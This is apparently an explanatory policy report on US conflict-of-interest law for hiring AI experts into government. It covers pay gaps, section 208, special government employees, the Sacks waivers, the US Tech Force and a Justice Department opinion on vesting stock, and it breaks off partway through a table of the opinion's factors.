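# How governments can hire scarce AI expertise without importing industry interests

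## Why governments lack AI experts and what counts as a conflict of interest

A government that wants to regulate, test or buy artificial intelligence needs staff who understand it. Most people who understand frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, work for a handful of companies, own shares in them or depend on their funding. Hiring them can therefore create a conflict of interest, which is a financial or personal stake that could affect an official's judgement on a matter before them. If enough such stakes build up, the result may be regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. But an agency that hires nobody with inside knowledge must rely on the companies' own account of what their models can do.

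### The public work and the people who can do it

The jobs that need this knowledge are mostly in testing, standards, purchasing and advice. In the United States, much of the testing falls to CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre founded as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writes technical guidance, for instance on how to secure AI agents that browse the web and run code by themselves. Every large agency also has to decide which AI systems to buy and how to integrate them with its existing systems. Political leaders need advisers who can tell them how AI is likely to develop. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, argues that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted AI's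 demand for electricity years in advance, and that the government had no such team.

LawAI, a legal research institute, interviewed practitioners in government, industry, universities and nonprofits for its report *Building AI Surge Capacity*. It found some AI expertise inside the US government, at CAISI (as it was then called), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the national laboratories, but described these teams as typically small and overextended. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, by contrast, employ hundreds of researchers on the safety and security of AI models. Others work at universities, federally funded research centres and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. LawAI was asking who could help in an emergency, which is a narrower question than who should staff a regulator, but the experts work in the same places outside emergencies.

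### The pay gap

The General Schedule, the fifteen-grade pay scale for most white-collar federal staff, is capped at $197,200 in 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) shows that in the Dallas area the top three steps of the highest grade all pay exactly that sum. Senior scientists can earn up to $228,000, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026), and cabinet secretaries earn $253,100, the top rate in its *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). Special authorities let agencies exceed the normal limits for some posts. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) gives a maximum of about $630 a day for outside experts whom an agency pays by the day.

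AI companies pay far more. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, which Kabir (2026) calculates as $106,920 per employee per month in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. That is the average cost to the company across all staff, not take-home pay. About $1.1 billion of it was stock, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same filing, which puts the staff at 5,300. Without stock, the remaining costs (salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes) are roughly $450,000 per person per year, more than twice the General Schedule ceiling. The gap would therefore remain even if AI share prices collapsed, though it would be far smaller.

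OpenAI is similar. Its stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across about 4,000 staff, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The problem extends beyond California. The 110 employees of OpenAI's London arm received an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, about two thirds of it in shares. That was 58 times the median for full-time workers in Britain and twice the London staff's average a year earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), citing the Guardian.

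Conflicts of interest depend more on what people already own than on what they earn. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, its employees held about $232 billion in equity, an average of some $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*). *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that this is a gross figure, calculated by multiplying the number of shares behind all employee options and restricted stock units (promises of future shares) by the $83 offer price. It therefore ignores what option holders must pay for their shares, and it presumably includes some unvested stock, which employees will own only on later dates. The equity is also very unevenly spread, with at least 400 early hires holding $100 million or more. The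 typical employee has much less than $44 million, but may well have more than a career in government would pay.

They also cannot sell their stock quickly. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company published its 2026 earnings. A researcher willing to sell everything to join the government that winter could have sold less than half.

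Money is only part of the explanation. LawAI found that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. It also found that security clearances can take longer and shut out the many AI experts in America who are not citizens. The America First Policy Institute also blames the low prestige of federal work, and notes that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission. It reports that the US Tech Force, a federal scheme for one- to two-year technical posts, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. That is encouraging, but an expression of interest requires no commitment, and the figure covers technologists of every sort, so we cannot tell from it how many people who have trained or tested a frontier model would come.

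### How an outside interest gets in

An engineer who leaves OpenAI to test models at CAISSI may still own OpenAI shares. They may feel loyal to their old colleagues or bear a grudge against them, and they may hope to return in two years at a higher salary. If OpenAI has only lent them to the government, it may still be paying them. Even an engineer with none of these ties may have picked up the company's views about which risks are serious and which critics are worth hearing.

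All five (shares, a past employer, a hoped-for employer, whoever pays the salary, and a shared outlook) could bias the engineer's judgement of an OpenAI model, but US law treats them very unevenly. Owning shares can make it a crime for the engineer to do the work. A mix of criminal and administrative rules, each with its own limits, covers the three kinds of tie to an employer, while the law does not regulate a shared outlook.

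### Shares and section 208

The central rule is section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute. It bars executive branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that has a "direct and predictable effect" on a financial interest they know they have. Prosecutors need not show that the official favoured anyone or made a bad decision. The statute also treats the interests of certain others as the official's own, including a spouse, a minor child, a business partner and any organisation that employs the official. Regulations exempt small shareholdings and diversified funds.

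Prosecutions are rare. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement records, listed two in fiscal year 2026 on its page *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. The low count could mean that officials comply, or that little effort goes into finding violations. Much of the enforcement happens earlier, when an agency's ethics officers review a new official's holdings and say what has to change.

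Section 208 applies only to a "particular matter", meaning a matter focused on identifiable people or companies, or on a defined group such as an industry. It does not cover broader policy. The impartiality rule in the last column, which deals mainly with personal and business ties, is narrower still.

| Type of matter | An AI example | Does section 208 apply? | Does the impartiality rule apply? |
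|---|---|---|---|
| Broad policy | A national plan for how schools, employers and the armed forces should adapt to AI | No | No |
| Particular matter of general applicability | A rule that all frontier developers must submit new models for testing | Yes | No |
| Particular matter involving specific parties | A test of one OpenAI model, or a contract to buy it | Yes | Yes |

A general rule can count as a "particular" matter. In 1978, government lawyers concluded that section 208 can cover rule-making and the deliberations of advisory committees, even where the outcome has a broad impact. The Justice Department reviewed and endorsed that conclusion in a later opinion. It is less clear how broad a matter must be to fall outside the section. In a handout of worked examples, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which supervises these rules across the executive branch, treats two matters as too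 broad to count: a change to safety regulation for all US employers and a decision to spend more on prosecuting white-collar crime. AI rules could fall on either side. A rule for every business that uses AI looks much like the one for all employers, while a rule for every business that trains models above a certain size covers a very small, defined group.

An official who does have a section 208 conflict has three main remedies. The simplest is recusal, which means not taking part in the matter. Most staff can recuse themselves without putting anything in writing, though the regulations call a written record prudent. Divestiture means selling or giving up the asset that causes the conflict, which frees the official to work on the matter. An ethics waiver is written permission to work on the matter despite the conflict. With recusal, the engineer at CAISI could at most test other companies'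 models. Divestiture would mean selling the OpenAI shares and giving up any unvested stock, which the engineer cannot sell because it has not been received yet. LawAI points out that this is unattractive to someone the government wants for only a few months.

### Employers past, future and present

If the engineer sells every share, Section 208 may no longer apply, but the separate impartiality rule still does. The Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), section 2635.502 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is an administrative rule and carries no criminal penalty of its own. The test is whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the official's impartiality. A job with one of the parties within the past year is enough to raise the question. In one example in the regulation, as published in eCFR, the government's online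 edition of its rules, the vice president of an electronics company resigns to join the Federal Aviation Administration. Even after cutting all financial ties with the company, the former vice president should keep out of a contract on which it is a subcontractor. Recusal on this ground lasts one year from the date of resignation.

An ethics official at the agency may authorise the work despite the bar if the government's interest in having this person do it outweighs the concern that others may doubt the agency's integrity. The regulation gives the example of a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission who used to work at a brokerage house. The agency may be unable to justify letting them investigate that house for insider trading, but it might let them review one of its routine filings. By the same reasoning, CAISSI might let a former OpenAI engineer check the company's paperwork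 but not judge whether its newest model is dangerous. The engineer's reputation for honesty does not count in favour of authorisation, but the difficulty of giving the work to someone else does, so the scarcer the AI expertise, the stronger the argument for letting a conflicted expert use it.

Officials face a longer bar, of two years, on taking part in a former employer's specific-party matters if that employer paid them more than $10,000 after learning that they might go into government. The longer bar does not apply if the payment was part of an established programme that treats other leavers equally well. On a plain reading, a company that sped up the release of promised shares only for staff who left for public office would trigger this rule.

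Both rules apply only to matters involving specific parties. In an example from the regulations, a former employee of a coal mine operator received such a payment and then joined the Department of the Interior. The employee may not decide whether the operator has to restore a particular mining site, but may help draft restoration law for the whole coal industry. Likewise, an engineer who left OpenAI last week and has sold all their shares may start work immediately on a rule covering every frontier developer, including OpenAI.

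Section 208 covers a prospective employer once an official is negotiating for a job there or has an arrangement to take one. The regulations also cover officials who are still seeking work. An official who has sent a résumé to a company, for example, must withdraw from matters that would directly and predictably affect it. Senior officials who file public financial disclosures must also report job negotiations in writing within three business days. But these rules all depend on some contact with the employer. An official who intends to apply to Anthropic next year and wants to be remembered there as reasonable, but has told nobody, has nothing to declare. It is hard to see how any rule about negotiations could cover this case, so governments also restrict what officials may do after they leave.

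Section 209 of the same title bars outside pay for government work. Its heading in the U.S. Code's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2012) chapter describes officials' salaries as "payable only by United States". There are exemptions, including one for special government employees, officials whom an agency expects to serve at most 130 days in any 365. Where an exemption allows a company to go on paying an official, section 208 still treats anyone who remains the company's employee as sharing its financial interests.

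The impartiality rule can cover an official's personal ties but not their beliefs. In one example, an official is testing a jet engine and their lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The official could justifiably decide to step back. But a note to the rule says that nothing in it suggests officials should stand aside because of their political, religious or moral views. The rule therefore doesn't cover a belief that AI regulation does more harm than good, or that AI may soon threaten human survival. This limit makes sense, because everyone who knows enough to be useful has opinions on the subject, and a government that screened out people with opinions would be choosing its experts by their politics. However, it also allows an official to obey every rule described here and still view the industry just as people in it do.

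### Why AI strains these rules

Frontier AI has only a handful of firms, so a general rule on testing before release, chip exports or liability for harm moves the value of each, often in a predictable direction. In an industry of thousands of firms, a general rule usually has little effect on the value of any one. If a new rule changed Anthropic's value by 1%, an employee with the average $44 million holding would gain or lose about $440,000, more than two years' pay at the top of the General Schedule. An employee with a tenth of that holding would gain or lose $44,000 from a rule they might be helping to write.

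Keeping an official out of one company's affairs is not enough either. If CAISI finds a fault in an OpenAI model and the release slips by three months, OpenAI's rivals benefit, so an official with Anthropic shares has some stake in the OpenAI test. Whether the effect is direct and predictable enough for section 208 to apply would depend on the facts. In a similar example in the impartiality rule, a federal employee who is trying to buy a restaurant from a property developer should stay out of both the developer's bid to lease offices to the government and a competitor's bid.

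The companies also own stakes in one another. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held primarily by "strategic business partners". In July 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* ran alongside news that AMD, a chip designer, would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon is also a large investor, and its report for the second quarter of 2026, quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, recorded upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion in the value of its Anthropic stock. An official who sells Anthropic stock but keeps a large holding in Amazon therefore still has a conflict of interest, though a smaller one.

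If the engineer owns shares, they may have to stay out of most of the work CAISSI wanted them for, including work on general rules. Without shares, the same engineer can help write the industry's rules from the first day, even though they have the same friends and perhaps the same hopes of going back. The law is strict about money and lenient about nearly everything else, which makes sense to the extent that money is what biases judgement.

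There are six competing views on what a government should do about this. It could hire experts as part-time officials who keep their outside interests, bring in company employees on leave, or borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. It could consult experts through advisory committees while they stay in their current jobs. It could pay enough to build its own permanent staff, or it could exclude people with industry ties altogether. The choice depends largely on four disputed questions: whether officials with industry ties decide differently, whether disclosing a conflict protects the public, whether recusal, divestiture and waivers work, and whether limits on later jobs protect independence or merely deter good applicants.

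## The case for part-time officials who keep outside interests

A government that cannot match an AI company's pay could instead hire people part-time and let them keep their outside jobs and investments. The US can hire them as special government employees (SGEs), who are limited to 130 days of work a year and face looser ethics rules than regular employees. The best-known recent example is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026 while remaining a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

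### Why supporters want people with a stake

One of Sacks's billionaire supporters has the slogan "No conflict, no interest" for this view, presumably meaning that people with nothing at stake in an industry have little reason to learn how it works. When Shontell asked Sacks about the slogan in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (2025), he replied that private-sector work teaches things that academia and think tanks do not. He said Washington is full of think-tank intellectuals with "little real-world experience, especially with technology", who cannot tell how much damage their ideas might do.

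Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, largely agrees. She recalls the 2018 hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch, then 84, asked Mark Zuckerberg what Facebook's business model was. She would rather have an AI investor shape policy than someone like Hatch. She accepts that Sacks and his friends will gain financially if he does the job well, but thinks this is probably a minor drawback compared with the benefit of having someone competent.

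Hatch is too easy a comparison, because voters chose him and no hiring rule could have replaced him. A government would ideally hire an adviser with Sacks's knowledge and none of his holdings. The case for part-timers therefore depends on such people being too scarce, or on their knowledge going out of date once they leave the industry.

LawAI argues both points, though more about engineers than investors. AI changes so fast that people working at the frontier usually have the most current knowledge. LawAI thinks that keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that existing pay ceilings probably rule it out. The skills needed also vary with the emergency, since a stolen model calls for different people than an AI-assisted biological attack does. LawAI therefore proposes a national AI reserve corps of experts with security clearances who would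 train together and become SGEs when called up. They would have pay and job protection like those of military reservists.

LawAI's proposal is for crises, but the point about stale knowledge also applies to routine work. An engineer who still spends half the week at a frontier company has worked on its current models, unlike one who left two years ago. Sacks gave much the same reason for working part-time, writing in December 2024 that he would spend half his time guiding policy in Washington and half in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge". The drawback is that such an official goes back every week to a business whose value may depend on what they did in government.

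### From dollar-a-year men to the 1962 law

The United States has hired businesspeople on these terms since the First World War, when industrialists came to Washington to organise war production for a dollar a year while their companies kept paying them. The government paid the dollar because it was generally banned from accepting free work. Industrialists returned in the Second World War, and during the Korean War Congress allowed the president to take on unpaid industry staff and exempt them from the conflict-of-interest statutes. By 1955 a House subcommittee under Emanuel Celler was investigating whether these officials were making policy for their own industries.

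For everyone without an exemption, the law was too strict. Its main provisions dated from the nineteenth century and treated a person who advised an agency for a few days a year much like a full-time official. A lawyer who gave such advice could commit a crime by representing a client in an unrelated claim against the government. In 1962 Congress rewrote the conflict-of-interest statutes and created the special government employee (SGE) as a middle category. Laws and regulations have used the category ever since to adjust how far some restrictions reach, according to the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) guide *Special Government Employees*.

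The guide also notes that the ethics laws mostly do not cover independent contractors. This helps the case for SGEs, because an agency that found the status too troublesome could often buy the same advice under a contract, with fewer safeguards.

### What the status changes

Section 202 of title 18, reproduced in FLRA's *Selected Conflict of Interest Statutes*, allows a special government employee (SGE) to work full-time or intermittently, with or without pay. A year has about 260 weekdays, so the 130-day limit allows six months of full-time work or a half-time job all year. A day counts if the government pays the SGE for it or the SGE does more than minimal work, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. A two-hour meeting therefore counts as a whole day. SGE status depends on how many days the agency expects the official to work when it makes the appointment, so an official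 who unexpectedly exceeds the limit does not lose the status at once.

Most ethics rules still apply to SGEs, though some apply less strictly, as the Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006) explains. These are the main differences:

| Rule | Regular employee | SGE |
|---|---|---|
| Outside pay for government work (section 209) | Barred | Allowed |
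| Representing others before the government (sections 203 and 205) | Barred in almost any particular matter in which the United States has an interest | Barred only in specific-party matters: those the SGE has worked on and, after more than 60 days' service in a year, any pending at their agency |
| Financial disclosure | Public for senior officials | Usually confidential; public only for high-ranking or highly paid SGEs who serve more than 60 days |
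| Work that affects one's own finances (section 208) | Barred without an exemption or waiver | The same |

The last row matters most for AI. The U.S. Congress' *SEER Act 2025* (2025), a bill on SGEs, includes a finding that section 208 covers them as it covers full-time staff. Suppose an OpenAI engineer spends two days a week at CAISI as an SGE. OpenAI may pay the engineer's full salary, even for the government days. But section 208 counts OpenAI's interests as the engineer's own, so without a waiver the engineer could not test an OpenAI model or help write a rule for all frontier developers. SGE status lets an expert keep an outside salary, but it doesn't remove the conflicts created by shares or an employer's interests, which are the larger obstacle for people from frontier companies.

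### Expert and consultant appointments

An agency needs legal authority to hire an SGE. For many outside specialists this is section 3109 of title 5, which lets agencies appoint experts and consultants for temporary or intermittent work without the usual competition. Most agencies can pay them no more than the top General Schedule rate before local additions, or about $630 a day in NIST's 2026 rates. At that rate 130 days of work would pay just under $82,000, less than Anthropic spent on its average employee in a single month of 2026. The authority therefore suits people with another income, who are also the most likely to have a conflict of interest.

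LawAI also notes that experts and consultants may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do. This prevents agencies from using consultants to bypass the civil service. At CAISI, an outside engineer could probably design a new kind of test or review a disputed result, but could not fill a vacancy on the team that runs the routine tests. The rule becomes more restrictive as an agency builds its own AI staff, because regular employees then do more of the work. LawAI would like Congress or the Office of Personnel Management to create a separate hiring authority for AI security specialists in a crisis.

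### What agencies know about their SGEs

Most SGEs have never been policy advisers with large portfolios. According to *Federal Workforce* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the government had 40,424 SGEs in December 2014. Only 1,138 of them, about 3%, were experts or consultants who did not sit on a federal board. From 2005 to 2014, agencies used an average of about 2,000 such experts and consultants a year, ranging from roughly 500 in 2013 to 3,100 in 2009.

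These numbers are shaky because some agencies could not reliably identify their own SGEs, as GAO also found. GAO blamed weak coordination within agencies and misunderstanding of what the designation meant (Government Executive, 2016). The State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had fixed similar problems by the time GAO reported.

The Government Accountability Office found no ethics problems specific to special government employees (SGEs) who did not serve on federal boards, and the Office of Government Ethics had reported few problems with SGEs generally. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary experts who come in for a few weeks. But an agency that does not know who its SGEs are cannot be sure that it has trained them or reviewed their investments, so it would struggle to notice violations.

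### David Sacks and the crypto waiver

Sacks's job was part-time from the start. In a May 2025 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited a press report that the incoming administration had created the role for Sacks and then scaled it back. According to the report, he did not want to give up his interests in Craft or take a full-time post that required confirmation.

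Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto-related investments, at least $85 million of it Sacks's own, according to NBC New York's *David Sacks sold $200 million in crypto-related holdings*. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that the portfolio had included Bitcoin and shares in the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood.

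Through Craft, he kept hard-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies. He also had interests in two investment vehicles that held crypto assets or might later hold them, and in March 2025 he was still selling three other holdings.

On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave Sacks an ethics waiver for his remaining interests. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the central sentence, which waives "any conflict of interest regarding particular matters of general applicability" in the crypto industry. This wording covers rules for crypto firms as a group but, on its face, not matters involving specific parties, such as an investigation of one exchange.

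Warrington acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments. But he reasoned that the private crypto stakes, at less than 3.8% of Sacks's investment assets, were too small to seem likely to affect the "integrity" of his work, which is the statutory test. According to a later letter from Senator Warren's office (2025), the waiver also relied on SGEs serving only temporarily.

A small percentage can still be a large sum. Shontell gives Sacks's net worth as an estimated $2 billion, and 3.8% of that would be $76 million. This is only a rough guide, since net worth and investment assets differ. Warren asked OGE for the actual total and for the release of Sacks's financial disclosure form. While the form stayed confidential, the public could not check the 3.8% figure on which the waiver depended.

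### The AI waiver and the 400 holdings

The White House posted a second memo, on AI, on 13 June 2025. Citing the memo, Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in the companies that build foundational AI models and in the largest cloud companies, including xAI and Meta. He also sold his Amazon holdings, according to NPR's report *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (Michigan Public, 2025). These sales removed some of the most obvious conflicts, since federal AI policy most directly affects frontier developers and their suppliers of computing power.

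NPR also found that Sacks and Craft still held more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. The New York Times had counted at least 449, according to a statement on Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Craft's investments included Replit, which makes an AI coding tool, and the defence contractor Anduril. "Ties to AI" is a loose description that fitted much of the software industry by 2025. The count also shows only how many companies might benefit from Sacks's decisions, not how much he stood to gain. A hundred small stakes in start-ups could be worth less than one large stake in xAI.

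Sacks helped shape many of the administration's main decisions on AI. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile but specific profile, lists several. He co-wrote the White House AI Action Plan, which called for less regulation and faster permits for data centres. In May 2025 he negotiated a deal that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 AI chips from American companies, and he later helped open chip sales to China. He also helped shape a December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. NPR reported that OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the order for months.

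### The argument over Sacks

Sacks defended himself on his podcast by saying that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments, and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve". SpaceDaily reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "I am grateful we have him", and Marc Benioff of Salesforce also defended him. Their praise is some evidence that Sacks understood the industry, but Altman was hardly neutral, since OpenAI wanted the order on state laws.

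Sacks also said that OGE had approved his waivers and had concluded that he had no conflicts of interest among Craft's investments. But he needed a waiver because his crypto work could affect investments he had kept. The March waiver also describes a smaller role for OGE. Warrington wrote that the White House had consulted the office, as the law requires, but that "ultimately, the waiver decision is within the sound discretion of the agency", which here meant the White House. Trump had fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier.

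Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". That comparison fits any valid section 208 waiver, since all of them permit work that would otherwise be a crime. Clark's more serious charges are that nobody had done the rigorous, objective analysis that is supposed to justify a waiver, and that the aim was to let Sacks profit from his position. The first charge was hard to answer because the disclosure form was confidential. The second is about motive, which neither the waiver nor the number of holdings can prove.

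White House conflict-of-interest waivers are rare. NOTUS's *The White House Gave an Anti-Fraud Leader a Conflict-of-Interest Waiver* counted five officials who had received one in Trump's second term. One was Jetson Leder-Luis, a Boston University professor who studies fraud and helped lead a task force against it. His wife held unvested Amazon stock with a projected value of $237,558. Warrington cited Leder-Luis's expertise and noted that he was one of several decision-makers and did not have the final say.

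Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, saw no serious ethics concern in the facts the White House gave in that waiver. She said that waivers can strike a balance by "protecting public confidence without cutting the government off from necessary expertise". Leder-Luis's case fits that description better than Sacks's. Leder-Luis's family had a modest stake in one company and others had the final say, whereas Sacks had interests across an industry and was the president's lead adviser on it.

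Warren also asked whether Sacks was really part-time. Her office calculated that he would have reached the 130-day limit on 29 May 2025 if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only the days on which he did government work. He could have stayed under the limit, since a strict half-time schedule would have used about 84 days by 17 September, the date of the letter and the administration's 167th business day. But a day in California would also count if answering official emails took more than minimal effort, and the number of days he had worked was not public.

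Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and one of Sacks's sharpest opponents, cared little about Sacks's investments. He told NPR, "My bigger problem is his judgment," and accused Sacks of caring about the industry's dominance and ignoring public safety. If Bannon was right, Sacks could have given the same advice even after selling all his shares.

The case is also a poor test of the argument about scarce technical knowledge. Sacks had been a founder, an executive and an investor, so he knew how technology companies raise money and what slows them down. This knowledge is useful to a president, but many people have it, including some who have retired or sold their companies. Far fewer people know how to find a dangerous capability in a new model, and the government's need for them is a weak reason to accept conflicts of interest in an official whose expertise is in business.

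Sacks's influence evidently did not depend on his SGE status. He resigned as an SGE in March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him as stepping back from daily involvement. But in September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI, and he told the network that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic".

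### Elon Musk

Elon Musk was also an SGE. He led the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting programme, while running Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI. He is not among the five officials on NOTUS's list, so he apparently served without a White House waiver. If so, section 208 required him to stay out of particular matters that affected his companies, a severe limit for someone reviewing spending across the whole government. The White House said Musk would step aside if a conflict arose, which left much of the judgement to him. He left at the end of May 2025, about when someone working every day since the inauguration would have reached 130 days. His job was to cut spending and staff, so his service is weak evidence of whether part-timers can supply AI expertise.

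### The plan to cut back

In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House planned to use far fewer SGEs. According to Raw Story's *Stephen Miller cracks down on White House cash loophole* (2026), which summarises the report, the chief of staff, Stephen Miller, wanted to put full-time hires first and stop what he saw as abuse of the status. Two people familiar with the plan said the White House would not scrap the status. Miller's wife, Katie, had worked in the White House as an SGE while advising private clients, though she later said she had taken leave from her job at a communications firm. Political Wire's *White House Trims Special Status for Private Sector Aides* (2026) quotes the Journal as saying that several prominent SGEs had recently left or were leaving.

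The report relies on unnamed sources and describes an intention, so the effect on AI hiring is uncertain. The Journal noted that earlier administrations mostly used SGEs on advisory boards or for narrow tasks. If the cut applied only to powerful advisers, an engineer could still help CAISI for a few weeks. An across-the-board cut would shut out people who need to keep an outside salary. It would do less to keep out investments like those Sacks kept, because a full-time official can also hold shares and receive a waiver.

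## The case for company employees on leave

A government can also bring in company staff full-time for a year or two and then let them return to their old jobs. The leading advocate in Washington is Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz who now runs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026), Kupor complains that Americans face a "false dichotomy" between a career in government and one in business. Federal employees make up less than 2% of the country's workforce, and he wants to draw on the other 98% without asking them to change careers.

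Kupor accepts that this may create conflicts of interest. He told Fortune that government tends to reject an idea once it sees "some modicum of risk", without considering what it might gain (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*). He would take some risk "as long as we feel like we can contain it". Sacks's supporters treated a stake in the industry almost as a qualification, but Kupor treats it as a risk, so his case depends on how large that risk is and whether the government can contain it.

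### The US Tech Force

Kupor's main project is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies in its first cohort. Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025) reports that stints last two years and that the agency pays $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Most recruits are early-career engineers and data scientists. OPM also wanted more than 100 experienced engineering managers from partner companies to lead them, and the people on leave would mainly be these managers.

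OPM named 29 partner companies at the launch, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. It later added nine more, including Scale AI, which supplies training data, and Cognition AI, which makes coding agents. Anthropic is on neither list. The partners offer training, nominate their own employees and have agreed to consider hiring people who finish the programme. A manager from Microsoft can therefore return there, and a young engineer who arrived with no ties to the industry spends two years knowing that 38 technology companies may hire them afterwards. It is disputed whether the hope of such a job changes officials' decisions.

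The Pentagon has also loosened the rules on later work. The Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the department removed the section 207 restrictions from its own exchange programme for company staff because they deterred applicants. Section 207 is the criminal statute on what officials may do after they leave.

Agencies hire Tech Force members under Schedule A, a set of exceptions to the normal competitive hiring process. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* points out that Congress has passed few laws that allow exchanges with companies. But Schedule A's paragraph on fellowships and similar programmes, in eCFR's *Part 213—Excepted Service*, already covers industry exchanges meant "to bring experienced practitioners to the agency". These appointments can last up to four years. The posts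 may not be "policy-determining", so an agency could use the paragraph to hire an engineer who builds a test for AI models, but not the official who decides what happens to a model that fails it.

Schedule A is supposed to be faster than ordinary competitive hiring, which takes about 100 days, but the Tech Force has still been slow to bring people in. By May 2026 agencies had hired roughly 200 people, but only ten had started work. By June about 60 had started. On 17 November Kupor put the number at "just about 500 engineers", half the goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed slow onboarding, and an official at the General Services Administration blamed the federal hiring preference for veterans.

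A lack of money may also have slowed hiring. LawAI's *US Tech Force* warned early on that OPM would recruit the candidates but agencies would have to find the money to pay them. It cited an older fellowship program in which OPM picked the finalists and agencies did the hiring, and half of the finalists never got a federal job. Still, 500 people in eleven months is about twice as many as the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge brought in over a year.

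The total includes the early-career recruits, so we can't tell from it how many managers came on leave. We also learn little from it about frontier AI, because the programme's listed projects mostly involve modernising old computer systems and introducing AI into agencies. LawAI noted that testing AI models was not among them, but thought such work would fit and might attract better applicants.

### The Justice Department opinion on unvested stock

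Tech Force members work full-time for a year or more, so they are regular employees, and the exemption that lets special government employees (SGEs) take outside pay does not apply to them. Unpaid leave stops the company salary, but at most technology companies unvested stock keeps vesting during leave. If that stock counted as pay for government work, section 209 would make it a crime both to give it and to receive it. Kupor called this an "existential challenge" for the programme, because nearly everyone he wanted to recruit had such stock.

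OPM asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about the problem. The office's legal opinions bind the executive branch but not the courts. Its reply, *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), is dated 3 March and concerns a hypothetical Company A, a large, publicly traded technology firm with many lines of business. In December 2024 Company A promised an employee stock that would vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years, provided only that the employee stayed with the company. In January 2026 the employee took unpaid leave for a twelve-month federal job.

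Suppose the block was worth $600,000. Four of the twelve instalments, or $200,000, would vest during the year in government, which is as much as the best-paid Tech Force member earns. If the employee resigned instead of taking leave, they would lose the eight instalments still to come, worth $400,000.

Section 209 bars outside pay only if it is compensation for government service. The Office of Legal Counsel looks for an "intentional, direct link" between the payment and the service, and weighs six factors to decide whether there is one.

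| Factor | Facts OPM supplied | How the office weighed them |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings between company and agency | Company A has contracts with the agency | A minor concern, unless the agency is small or the contract is large for either side |
| Employee's power to help the company | Technical work at grade 14, no policymaking, recusal from matters affecting Company A | Recusal largely removes the concern |
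| Company's stated intent | Company A will confirm that it is not paying for government work | Favourable, but a low bar |
| Signs of another motive | The stock rewards past work and encourages people to stay | Favourable |
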